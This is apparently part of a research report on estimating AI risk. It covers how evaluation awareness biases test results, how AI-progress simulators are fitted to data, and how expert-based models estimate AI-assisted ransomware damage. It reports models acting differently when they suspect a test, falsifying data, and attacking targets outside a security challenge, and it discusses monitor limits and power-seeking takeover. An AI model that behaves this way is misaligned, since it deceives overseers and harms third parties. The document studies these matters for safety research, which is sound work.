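Both deployment simulation and tail estimation assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model with evaluation awareness may not. Statistically, its test results are then data from a different process. If s is the share of cases in which the model thinks it is being tested, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not).

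Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. It rarely suspects a test in real use, so the true rate there is close to 1%. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 0.55%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.145%, about a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias, as with any misspecified statistical model.

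The bias can also make a test overstate how much a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. That belief is also dangerous when it is mistaken. In the four Anthropic incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

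Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses how the model is overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first measure shows whether a model could recognise a test if it tried, and the others show whether it raised the subject unprompted. The categories overlap. In one transcript published by OpenAI, a model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear which it believed it was in.

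Replayed conversations look far more natural. On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A forecast requires a new model to continue an older model's conversations, which could make the new model more suspicious.

The figures for Astra are less reassuring. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the simulation and how much to Astra. OpenAI considers the judge's verdict more informative. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons, so it did only slightly better than chance. OpenAI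 also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in real and simulated use.

Hand-built tests perform much worse. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often expressed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

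One remedy is to count only the cases in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested. When OpenAI did this with the coding tasks, Astra's reduction in severe flags was 57%, compared with 53% across all cases. That is some evidence that awareness did not produce the improvement. However, a model can suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning, and the remaining cases are a biased sample. If the scenarios with the greatest temptations look the most artificial, excluding suspicious cases removes the ones that matter most. Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem, but it can only include temptations that users have already created.

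### What remains out of reach

Even within the first step, these methods mostly measure agents that go too far while trying to finish a task. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and says that only false alarms and artificial cases made to test the monitor have ever triggered it. An agent trying to set up a rogue deployment would belong at that level, and with no real cases recorded, the probability of such an attempt is very uncertain.

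Researchers can explore such situations with hand-built tests, but these measure only how often a model misbehaves once it is in one. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. To estimate a rate for real use, the 12% would have to be multiplied by how often agents encounter that situation with equally vague instructions. Records of past use could provide that frequency for familiar situations, but not for a model with new tools or permissions. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

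The second step is the probability *m* that people miss the misbehaviour. A forecast of flags is not enough to estimate *m*, because it leaves out whatever the grader overlooks. Planting known cases, as suggested earlier, would measure *m* only for misbehaviour that resembles those cases. The simulations also stop too early. Deployment simulation generates one further turn, which for an agent may include many tool calls, but an agent that escaped notice could keep working for days while staff responded to its actions.

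None of these simulations covers the third step, from undetected misbehaviour to large-scale harm. The probability of that step, *h*, depends on what other people, companies and governments do after the agent has acted, and no archive of past conversations records what they do.

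## Can simulations of AI progress be fitted to data?

Forecasters have written simulators of how quickly AI systems will take over the work of developing better AI systems. They predict dates and growth rates, not harm, but the pace of progress affects every step of the chain. Faster progress means more capable agents next year and less time for companies to improve their monitoring. For years, forecasters ran these simulators almost entirely forwards, from assumed inputs to predictions, but in November 2026 one group did something very close to ABC.

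### From computing power to automation

Tom Davidson's takeoff model treats AI research as many tasks. AI systems can do more of these tasks as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used for AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Automating tasks speeds up research, which improves the software and so raises effective compute again. The user has to guess how much effective compute AI needs to do every task, and how much less it needs to do a fifth of them.

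*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises 10,000 runs of this model, each with different parameter values. Epoch AI also built its own model, GATE, in which growth in the wider economy feeds back into AI progress.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on work inside one leading company. In the first stage, AI becomes able to replace all the company's coders, a milestone called the automated coder. In the second, AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste, until it makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

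All these forecasts come from forward Monte Carlo runs, so they show what the forecaster's prior implies. Data affect them only when the forecaster picks the distributions or sets the model's starting point. With ABC, the forecaster would keep only the runs whose output came close to some measurement, such as how much AI is speeding up researchers this year.

New inputs alone can change these forecasts a great deal. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in computing power and software since he chose those settings.

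### What a speedup of 1.5 can tell us

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a version with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how steeply automation rises with effective compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1.

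The term L / (1 − f) appears because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a third of the tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the other two thirds and get through 1.5 times as much work. Their speedup is therefore 1 / (1 − f), provided that AI finishes its own tasks quickly enough never to hold them up. Combining this with the second equation gives

speedup − 1 = (C × S / E)^v.

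Suppose a company measures a speedup of 1.5, so that AI has automated one third of its research tasks. The left side of the equation is then 0.5. It would double to 1 at half automation and rise 198-fold to 99 at 99% automation. Effective compute would therefore have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/v) to reach half automation and 198^(1/v) to reach 99%. Kwa thinks 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. He assumes that in early 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

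| | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup today | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth in effective compute to reach half automation | 2.8 times | 18 times |
| Growth in effective compute to reach 99% | 2,800 times | 4 billion times |
| Years to reach 99% at 13-fold growth a year | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Speedup after one such year | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The years are rough, because they leave out the extra progress that automation brings and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029. The median date for 99% automation in his full model is 2032.

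A measured speedup of 1.5 fits both columns equally well. If automation is slow, half automation is simply further away. One measurement gives one equation, and v and E are both unknown. A second measurement at a different level of effective compute would separate them:

1/v = log(growth in effective compute) / log(growth in speedup − 1)

If effective compute grew 13-fold and the speedup rose from 1.5 to 2.5, then speedup − 1 would have tripled and 1/v would be 2.3. But the measurements have to be precise. If the first speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 and the second from 2.2 to 2.8, then 1/v could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.8, which is a wider range than Kwa started with.

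Kwa suggests several ways to collect such data, including randomised trials, surveys of staff and repeated studies over time. He also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, which would provide data at two levels of effective compute without waiting for a second date.

Existing records are harder to use than they look. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 contained more than 24 hours of work, rising to 8% a year later. Epoch treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or different things.

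*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) anchored the AI Futures Model on a similar pair of quantities: the current speedup of coding, and the time that speedup − 1 takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for the automated coder. Going from 2 to 20 means that speedup − 1 grows from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. If today's speedup were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take nearly nine doublings, or almost four years.

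At 13-fold growth a year, a five-month doubling time corresponds to a 1/v of about 1.5, the fast end of Kwa's range. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would put 1/v at 1.1, outside that range. The surveys don't necessarily contradict the range, because they are about coding and Kwa's model covers all AI research. But anyone fitting Kwa's model to coding data would have to account for this difference in scope.

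### Dates that depend on a guess

The original AI Futures Model relied on the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for the task. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

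A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the time horizon has to double 15 more times and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, all 15 take five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 2.6 years, and if each takes 10% more, 10.6 years. The first three doublings would take about 12, 11 and 13 months in these three cases, so a year of data would hardly distinguish between the fastest and slowest, even though their total times differ by eight years.

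Some assumptions are even harder to test. In Kwa's model, the automated share of work approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all the coding. The two curves are nearly the same while AI does only a third or a half of the work, so no measurement made at that stage could distinguish them.

The forecasts have also moved for reasons other than data. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation became about three to five years later. The project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, made the date about a year and a half earlier, partly because of new time horizon measurements. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon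 he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His judgement may have been sound, but readers can't tell how far the new measurements alone would have moved the forecast.

In August, Kokotajlo anchored the model in three ways and got almost the same date for the automated coder each time, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. He had chosen the parameter values for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the values.

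The usual way to settle such doubts is a backtest, which runs the model from a past date and compares its output with what happened next. Kwa would like to backtest his model but thinks this is probably infeasible, because the model mainly describes automation, which was minimal before 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared an earlier scenario with what happened. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This is a useful check on one storyline, but it can't show whether a simulator's probabilities are right. To check those, forecasters need measurements of the quantities the simulator predicts. An author at the AI Futures Project told a reader that he was eager for real data on how much AI was speeding up research, to compare with the model.

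### Keeping the runs that match

He got an estimate in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

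Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (for comparison, 2^0.8 is 1.74). They left the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched this figure in November 2026. This is rejection ABC with a single summary statistic, though they don't call it that. In the median run they kept, AI that makes human researchers obsolete arrives in February 2027.

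They then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This moved the forecast later, because many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been rising faster than the May figure implies. Like the second measurement in Kwa's model, the May figure provides information about the rate of change as well as the level.

The filter worked as intended, but it also exposed a problem with the model. In August, even the authors' most aggressive distribution gave a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model did badly on an out-of-sample test within three months. Filtering cannot correct a flaw in the model's structure, because it only selects among runs the model can already produce.

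Suppose Lifland and colleagues had thought in August that there was a 10% chance that their model lacked something important, and that an acceleration of 1.7 would have had a probability of 30% in that case. If the probability under the existing model was 4%, the November estimate would raise the chance that something was missing from 10% to 45%. The dates from the filtered runs would then deserve only about half the weight. Lifland and colleagues look for explanations in both the parameters and the structure of the model but reach no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

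#### How solid is the observation?

The figure of 1.7 has a wide margin of error. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range, the factor due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. At 1.2, the November factor would be no higher than the one Lifland and colleagues used for May. An ABC analysis should allow for this uncertainty with a tolerance or an explicit error term, as history matching does with its observation variance.

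Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that part of the acceleration probably came instead from faster growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments, which METR did not rule out as an important cause. In one forecaster's model, having twice as much computing power as the trend would predict speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important. If so, each would account for a factor of about 1.4, and a filter set at 1.4 would probably give later dates than one set at 1.7.

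The two causes are also likely to rise together, because a company has good reason to give researchers more computing power when AI makes them more productive. We therefore can't estimate how much each cause contributes from the overall pace of progress, but we could from the company's own records of computing use.

Another difficulty is that researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of 1.7 to speed up progress by 1.7. In Kwa's model, research output depends on labour raised to the power α, which is at most 0.35. At that value, automation would have to speed up labour by a factor of 4.6 to raise output by a factor of 1.7, which means automating 78% of tasks. If α were 0.2, automation would have to speed up labour by a factor of 14, which means automating 93% of tasks.

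Reports from inside the companies differ too much to settle whether speedups are that large. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models, and doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speedup of about 1.3 times. That probably understates AI's whole contribution, because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI, and Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

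Even a precise measurement would leave the later stages of the model untested. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. It doesn't show that automated researchers would soon produce AI that surpasses experts in every other field. That step may require data that are slow to collect. If a parameter affects only that step, filtering on today's acceleration won't change the parameter's distribution unless the prior links it to the parameters of earlier stages.

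### How economists do it

Economists already use neural inference on simulators of whole economies. Their agent-based models simulate thousands of firms, households and banks trading with one another, which makes the likelihood intractable. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) explains that earlier Bayesian methods often needed hundreds of thousands of runs. Some also treated each observation as an independent fluctuation around a fixed level, which would be useless for AI progress because the trend is what needs explaining. The paper tests neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation on economic models and finds that they typically give more accurate results from far fewer simulations.

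*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to the 38 OECD member countries, most of which are rich. Each simulated firm or household represents 1,000 real ones. The researchers took what they could from records, such as tax rates and household wealth, and used inference for behaviour that nobody can observe directly. The seven parameters that mattered most govern how firms set their production targets and prices.

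They then forecast five quantities, including national output and inflation, for three years ahead from a range of starting dates. In 33 of the 38 countries, the fitted model had lower errors on all five than both an older agent-based model and a simple statistical one. Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than another, favoured the fitted model over the older agent-based one only 65% of the time.

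AI forecasters could divide the work in the same way. Companies know how many researchers and how much computing power they have, so inference could concentrate on v, E and β. Kwa's model is also small enough to run millions of times without a surrogate. But there is much less data to fit it to. Wiese and colleagues had regular economic statistics from 38 countries and could test their forecasts repeatedly, while AI forecasters have a handful of companies and about two years in which automation has been noticeable.

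Those companies are also changing quickly. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, address the problem that a network trained on one version of a simulator can become inaccurate when the process changes. They tried four ways to update a trained network with a limited number of new simulations, and none was consistently the most accurate. All four require a simulator of the new process, so somebody first has to notice the change and add it to the simulator.

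### The case for writing the model down

The modellers know about most of these weaknesses and argue that doing without a model is worse. A forecaster who relies on intuition still has to weigh computing power, software progress and automation against one another, but nobody can check the result. The AI Futures Project adds that an explicit model shows which arguments matter most, and that extrapolating trends has probably had a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo writes that he doesn't trust the model very much but trusts no other single method more.

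Kwa's simpler model, which has eight parameters, also predicts extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s. This is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's conclusions don't depend on its finer details. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa describes his parameter ranges as educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models.

The November surprise is a better argument for explicit models, even though the model did badly. Its distributions had been published in August, so its developers and their critics could see exactly how improbable METR's estimate had been. Someone with only a general sense that progress was fast could have felt in hindsight that an acceleration of 1.7 was no surprise.

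More data may not make the forecasts more certain. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should narrow the range of dates, an AI Futures Project author replied that it should on average but could easily widen it. In Bayesian inference generally, data reduce uncertainty when averaged over all the results possible under the model, but a surprising result can increase it. Forecasters can prepare for this by publishing in advance what several differently built simulators predict for the next measured speedup. The result would then help them choose between simulators as well as between parameter values.

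## Where do the probabilities in published AI risk models come from, and could inference improve them?

Models of AI progress forecast what AI will be able to do, not how much damage it will cause. Risk models estimate the probability of harm or its cost in money, and they mostly rely on expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each listed risk would be over five years.

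Some of the most detailed models come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The full list has 560 combinations, so experts help to pick a few representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
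3. Estimate these quantities for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

For crime, the quantities multiply:

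yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to states stealing weapon designs.

### Ten gangs with 200 attempts each

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, which averages about $100,000. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such gangs by narrowing down a larger group:

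| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, who carry out attacks with rented ransomware | 700 | Extrapolated from one large ransomware operation |
| Those that are gangs of about ten | 200 | Assumed to be about a third |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 80 | Assumed to be 40%, guided by data on victims |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data | 32 | 40%, from one of several conflicting sources |
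| Those that break in through a software flaw | About 10 | 29%, from a survey |

According to other sources in the report, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve stolen data, though some of those gangs may not use encryption. If 80% of gangs both stole and encrypted data, the final estimate would be 19, which is within the report's range of 1 to 40.

The researchers had three estimates of how many attempts a gang makes each year: about 150 based on the working hours of ten people, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

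The figure of 350 attempts a year depends on an assumed success rate. The records suggest that each criminal succeeds three or four times a year, so a gang of ten would succeed about 35 times. Dividing by a success rate of 10% gives 350 attempts, but a rate of 5% would give 700. As with the incident reports in the earlier example, the data determine the product of the number of attempts and the success rate, but not either factor alone.

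The best guesses give a baseline of 10 × 200 × 10% = 200 successful attacks a year. If victims pay in about 30% of cases, as the report assumes, the gangs collect roughly $6 million in ransoms. The average in a simulation is higher because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. For quantities such as these, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

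If we treat the stated ranges as absolute limits, the averages are 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts, which gives an average of 309 successful attacks if the two numbers are independent.

The success rate is the product of the probabilities of up to eleven steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. Eleven steps that each succeed 81% of the time give an overall rate of 10%. If AI raised each step to 90%, the overall rate would be 31%, so a modest error in judging each step could triple the forecast.

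### How a test score becomes a crime forecast

SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. For each quantity, experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones but usually failed at harder ones. They then estimated what the quantity would be if the gangs had that system.

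For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a stated confidence for each of the 50 estimates. They then discussed their answers and made a second set of estimates. This took so much work that Murray and colleagues did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

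The report acknowledges that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these quantities. The experts estimate that connection, and the Monte Carlo simulation only carries their uncertainty through to the final figure. If all nine experts overestimate how much AI helps a gang, the final figure will be too high, however many times the simulation runs.

Experts seem better at judging the baseline than the effect of AI. To check the reviewing process, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. But when estimating AI's effect, one expert put the probability for gangs with AI at a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

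The human experts also predicted a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would be a hindrance, and partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often too narrow and left out the baseline's long upper tail.

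*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that using language models to judge the risks of language models is circular. It also describes the heavy use of expert judgement as partly a way to make up for tests that don't measure what risk models need.

### Is the benchmark a usable proxy?

A proxy is usable only if researchers can check its mechanism separately, it will continue to share causes with its target, and it has passed a test on new data from the real system.

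The mechanism is plausible for some steps, since an AI system that finds flaws in real software should help a gang that breaks in through such flaws. It is much less plausible for phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, because neither benchmark tests this skill. Yet the phishing scenario showed the largest increase in damage from current AI. The simulated experts justified the increase by AI's ability to write personalised emails and research targets. They were relying mostly on general knowledge about AI, not on the benchmark score.

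Converting a score into a level of ability adds another error. The best system on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The model converts that total into the largest number of tasks, counting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. That number is 14, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th gives 120. The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved two of those and three much harder ones.

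Benchmark scores and damage share only some causes. Developers can raise a score by training on similar tasks, without helping criminals much. Damage also depends on how quickly companies fix their software and whether victims pay. SaferAI holds defences fixed in its models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

The proxy hasn't passed the third test either. The best Cybench scores rose from about 20% to about 60% during 2025, so researchers could compare the models' predictions with later crime. But in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that AI risk modelling still lacked this kind of validation.

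### An existential catastrophe in six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a similar calculation to the whole of humanity in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
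| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Increasing only the two 40% figures to 60% would bring the product to nearly 12%.

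In 2022, a writer using the name Froolow replaced the single figures with distributions and ran the argument as a Monte Carlo model. This can change the result without any new evidence. Suppose the correct probability for each of the two premises at 40% is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. If the two are independent, the average risk is still 5%, but the median is only 2%. If they are always both high or both low, the average rises to 8%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption takes work, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

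Data could help with the early premises. If the first two turned out to be true, the product would double to 10%, but only because we had learned that people can and want to build such systems. The estimate would still depend on Carlsmith's judgement of the later premises, which concern whether those systems would take over.

### Borrowing data from something similar

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests using data from systems that resemble AI until enough AI data exist. His example is a delivery business that replaces its warehouse staff with AI-driven robots. Nobody has long records of how such robots fail, but engineers have failure records for ordinary automated machinery.

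One version keeps the machinery's distribution for most cases and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_machinery(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F gives the probability that a delay or loss is no larger than t. The machinery records determine the first part, while experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part.

Suppose ordinary failures cost an average of $1 per order and an extreme failure costs $10,000. If ε, the probability of an extreme failure on each order, is 1 in 100,000, extreme failures add 10 cents to the average cost per order. If ε is 1 in 10,000, they add $1, bringing the total to $2. Now suppose the business fills 10,000 orders without an extreme failure. The chance of that is 90% under the lower value of ε and 37% under the higher one, so the result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower value. The borrowed records make the model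 look well grounded, but ε, its most important number, remains a guess until the business has filled many more orders.

Perrier's other version starts with the old system's distribution and refits it as data on the AI system arrive. If the fit is poor, the analyst switches to another distribution, such as one with a heavier tail. This is inference, but it doesn't need simulation if the business records each stage separately, because the distributions he uses have a known likelihood. Likelihood-free methods would be useful if the business recorded only the total delay from several stages that affect one another.

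The method works best when people agree on what the new system resembles. A new warehouse robot, for example, is a lot like older ones. But someone modelling a loss of control over AI would have to decide whether it is more like an industrial accident, a computer worm or a coup, and that choice could largely determine the result.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can usually support a probability with how often similar events have happened or with a well-tested theory. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so in their view the estimates are only personal judgements expressed as numbers.

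A good forecasting record also doesn't show that someone can estimate very small risks. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. The event will almost certainly not happen, and the usual scoring rules will hardly penalise her for being wrong by a factor of 100.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI reply to this kind of scepticism in two ways. They hope that published numbers will let experts pinpoint their disagreements. The ransomware model supports this, because anyone who doubts that 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data can change that figure and see the effect. The researchers also point out that numerical predictions are easier to refute than verbal ones. Almost any result would fit a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage, but if a model predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly figures hardly move, they say its estimates need a review.

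The second reply works well for cybercrime, which causes damage every year, but not for Carlsmith's last two premises, which only the catastrophe itself would test. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against estimates of extinction than against estimates of ransomware damage.

Even for cybercrime, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. In SaferAI's formula, for example, halving the chance of success halves the damage, whether there are 10 gangs or 40.

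Regulators who want to set a limit on acceptable risk need an accurate estimate of the total risk. In the United States, for example, the aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues caution that AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many of them may give only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

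### What a comparison with recorded damage could add

SaferAI's ransomware model is already most of a simulator. It draws a number of gangs, a number of attempts and a success rate, and produces a yearly total. To use it for inference, an analyst would add a final stage that generates records such as police reports and insurance claims. She could then run ABC, keeping the runs whose simulated records resemble the real ones.

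SaferAI currently takes all the values for a run from one expert and picks every expert equally often. ABC would give more weight to experts whose values matched the records, because they would supply more of the surviving runs.

Suppose one expert's values imply 400 successful attacks next year and another's imply 2,000. If a quarter of attacks come to light, the records should show 100 or 500. They show 120. How far this favours the first expert depends on the quality of the records. If the model and records together are typically off by a factor of two, the odds in her favour are about 8 to 1. If they are typically off by a factor of four, the odds are only 1.7 to 1. (Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

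A failed prediction would also be hard to interpret. Recorded attacks might rise by only about 20% for very different reasons:

| Effect of AI on a gang's successful attacks | Share of gangs using AI | Attacks stopped by new defences | Total, compared with before AI | Total if every gang used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2% | None | 1.2 times | 10 times |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 88% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
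| 1.2 times as many | 100% | None | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

SaferAI's models assume that every attacker has full access to AI. The small increase would show that at least one assumption was wrong, but not whether the experts had overestimated what AI can do. If few gangs had adopted AI, the large increase might still come later.

Other kinds of evidence could separate these explanations. AI companies' usage logs contain some information about how many criminals use their systems. An uplift study could measure AI's effect on each user by giving the same hacking challenge to two groups, only one of which has AI. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions for such studies in advance, which would make a fair test of the experts. However, uplift studies can measure only existing AI systems, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic trial.

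Murray and colleagues name a prediction that security firms might be able to check. One of their ransomware models implies that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out noticeably more attacks that combine theft with encryption. If the firms saw no such rise, the analyst could use the number of gangs known to have AI to judge whether slow adoption could plausibly explain its absence.

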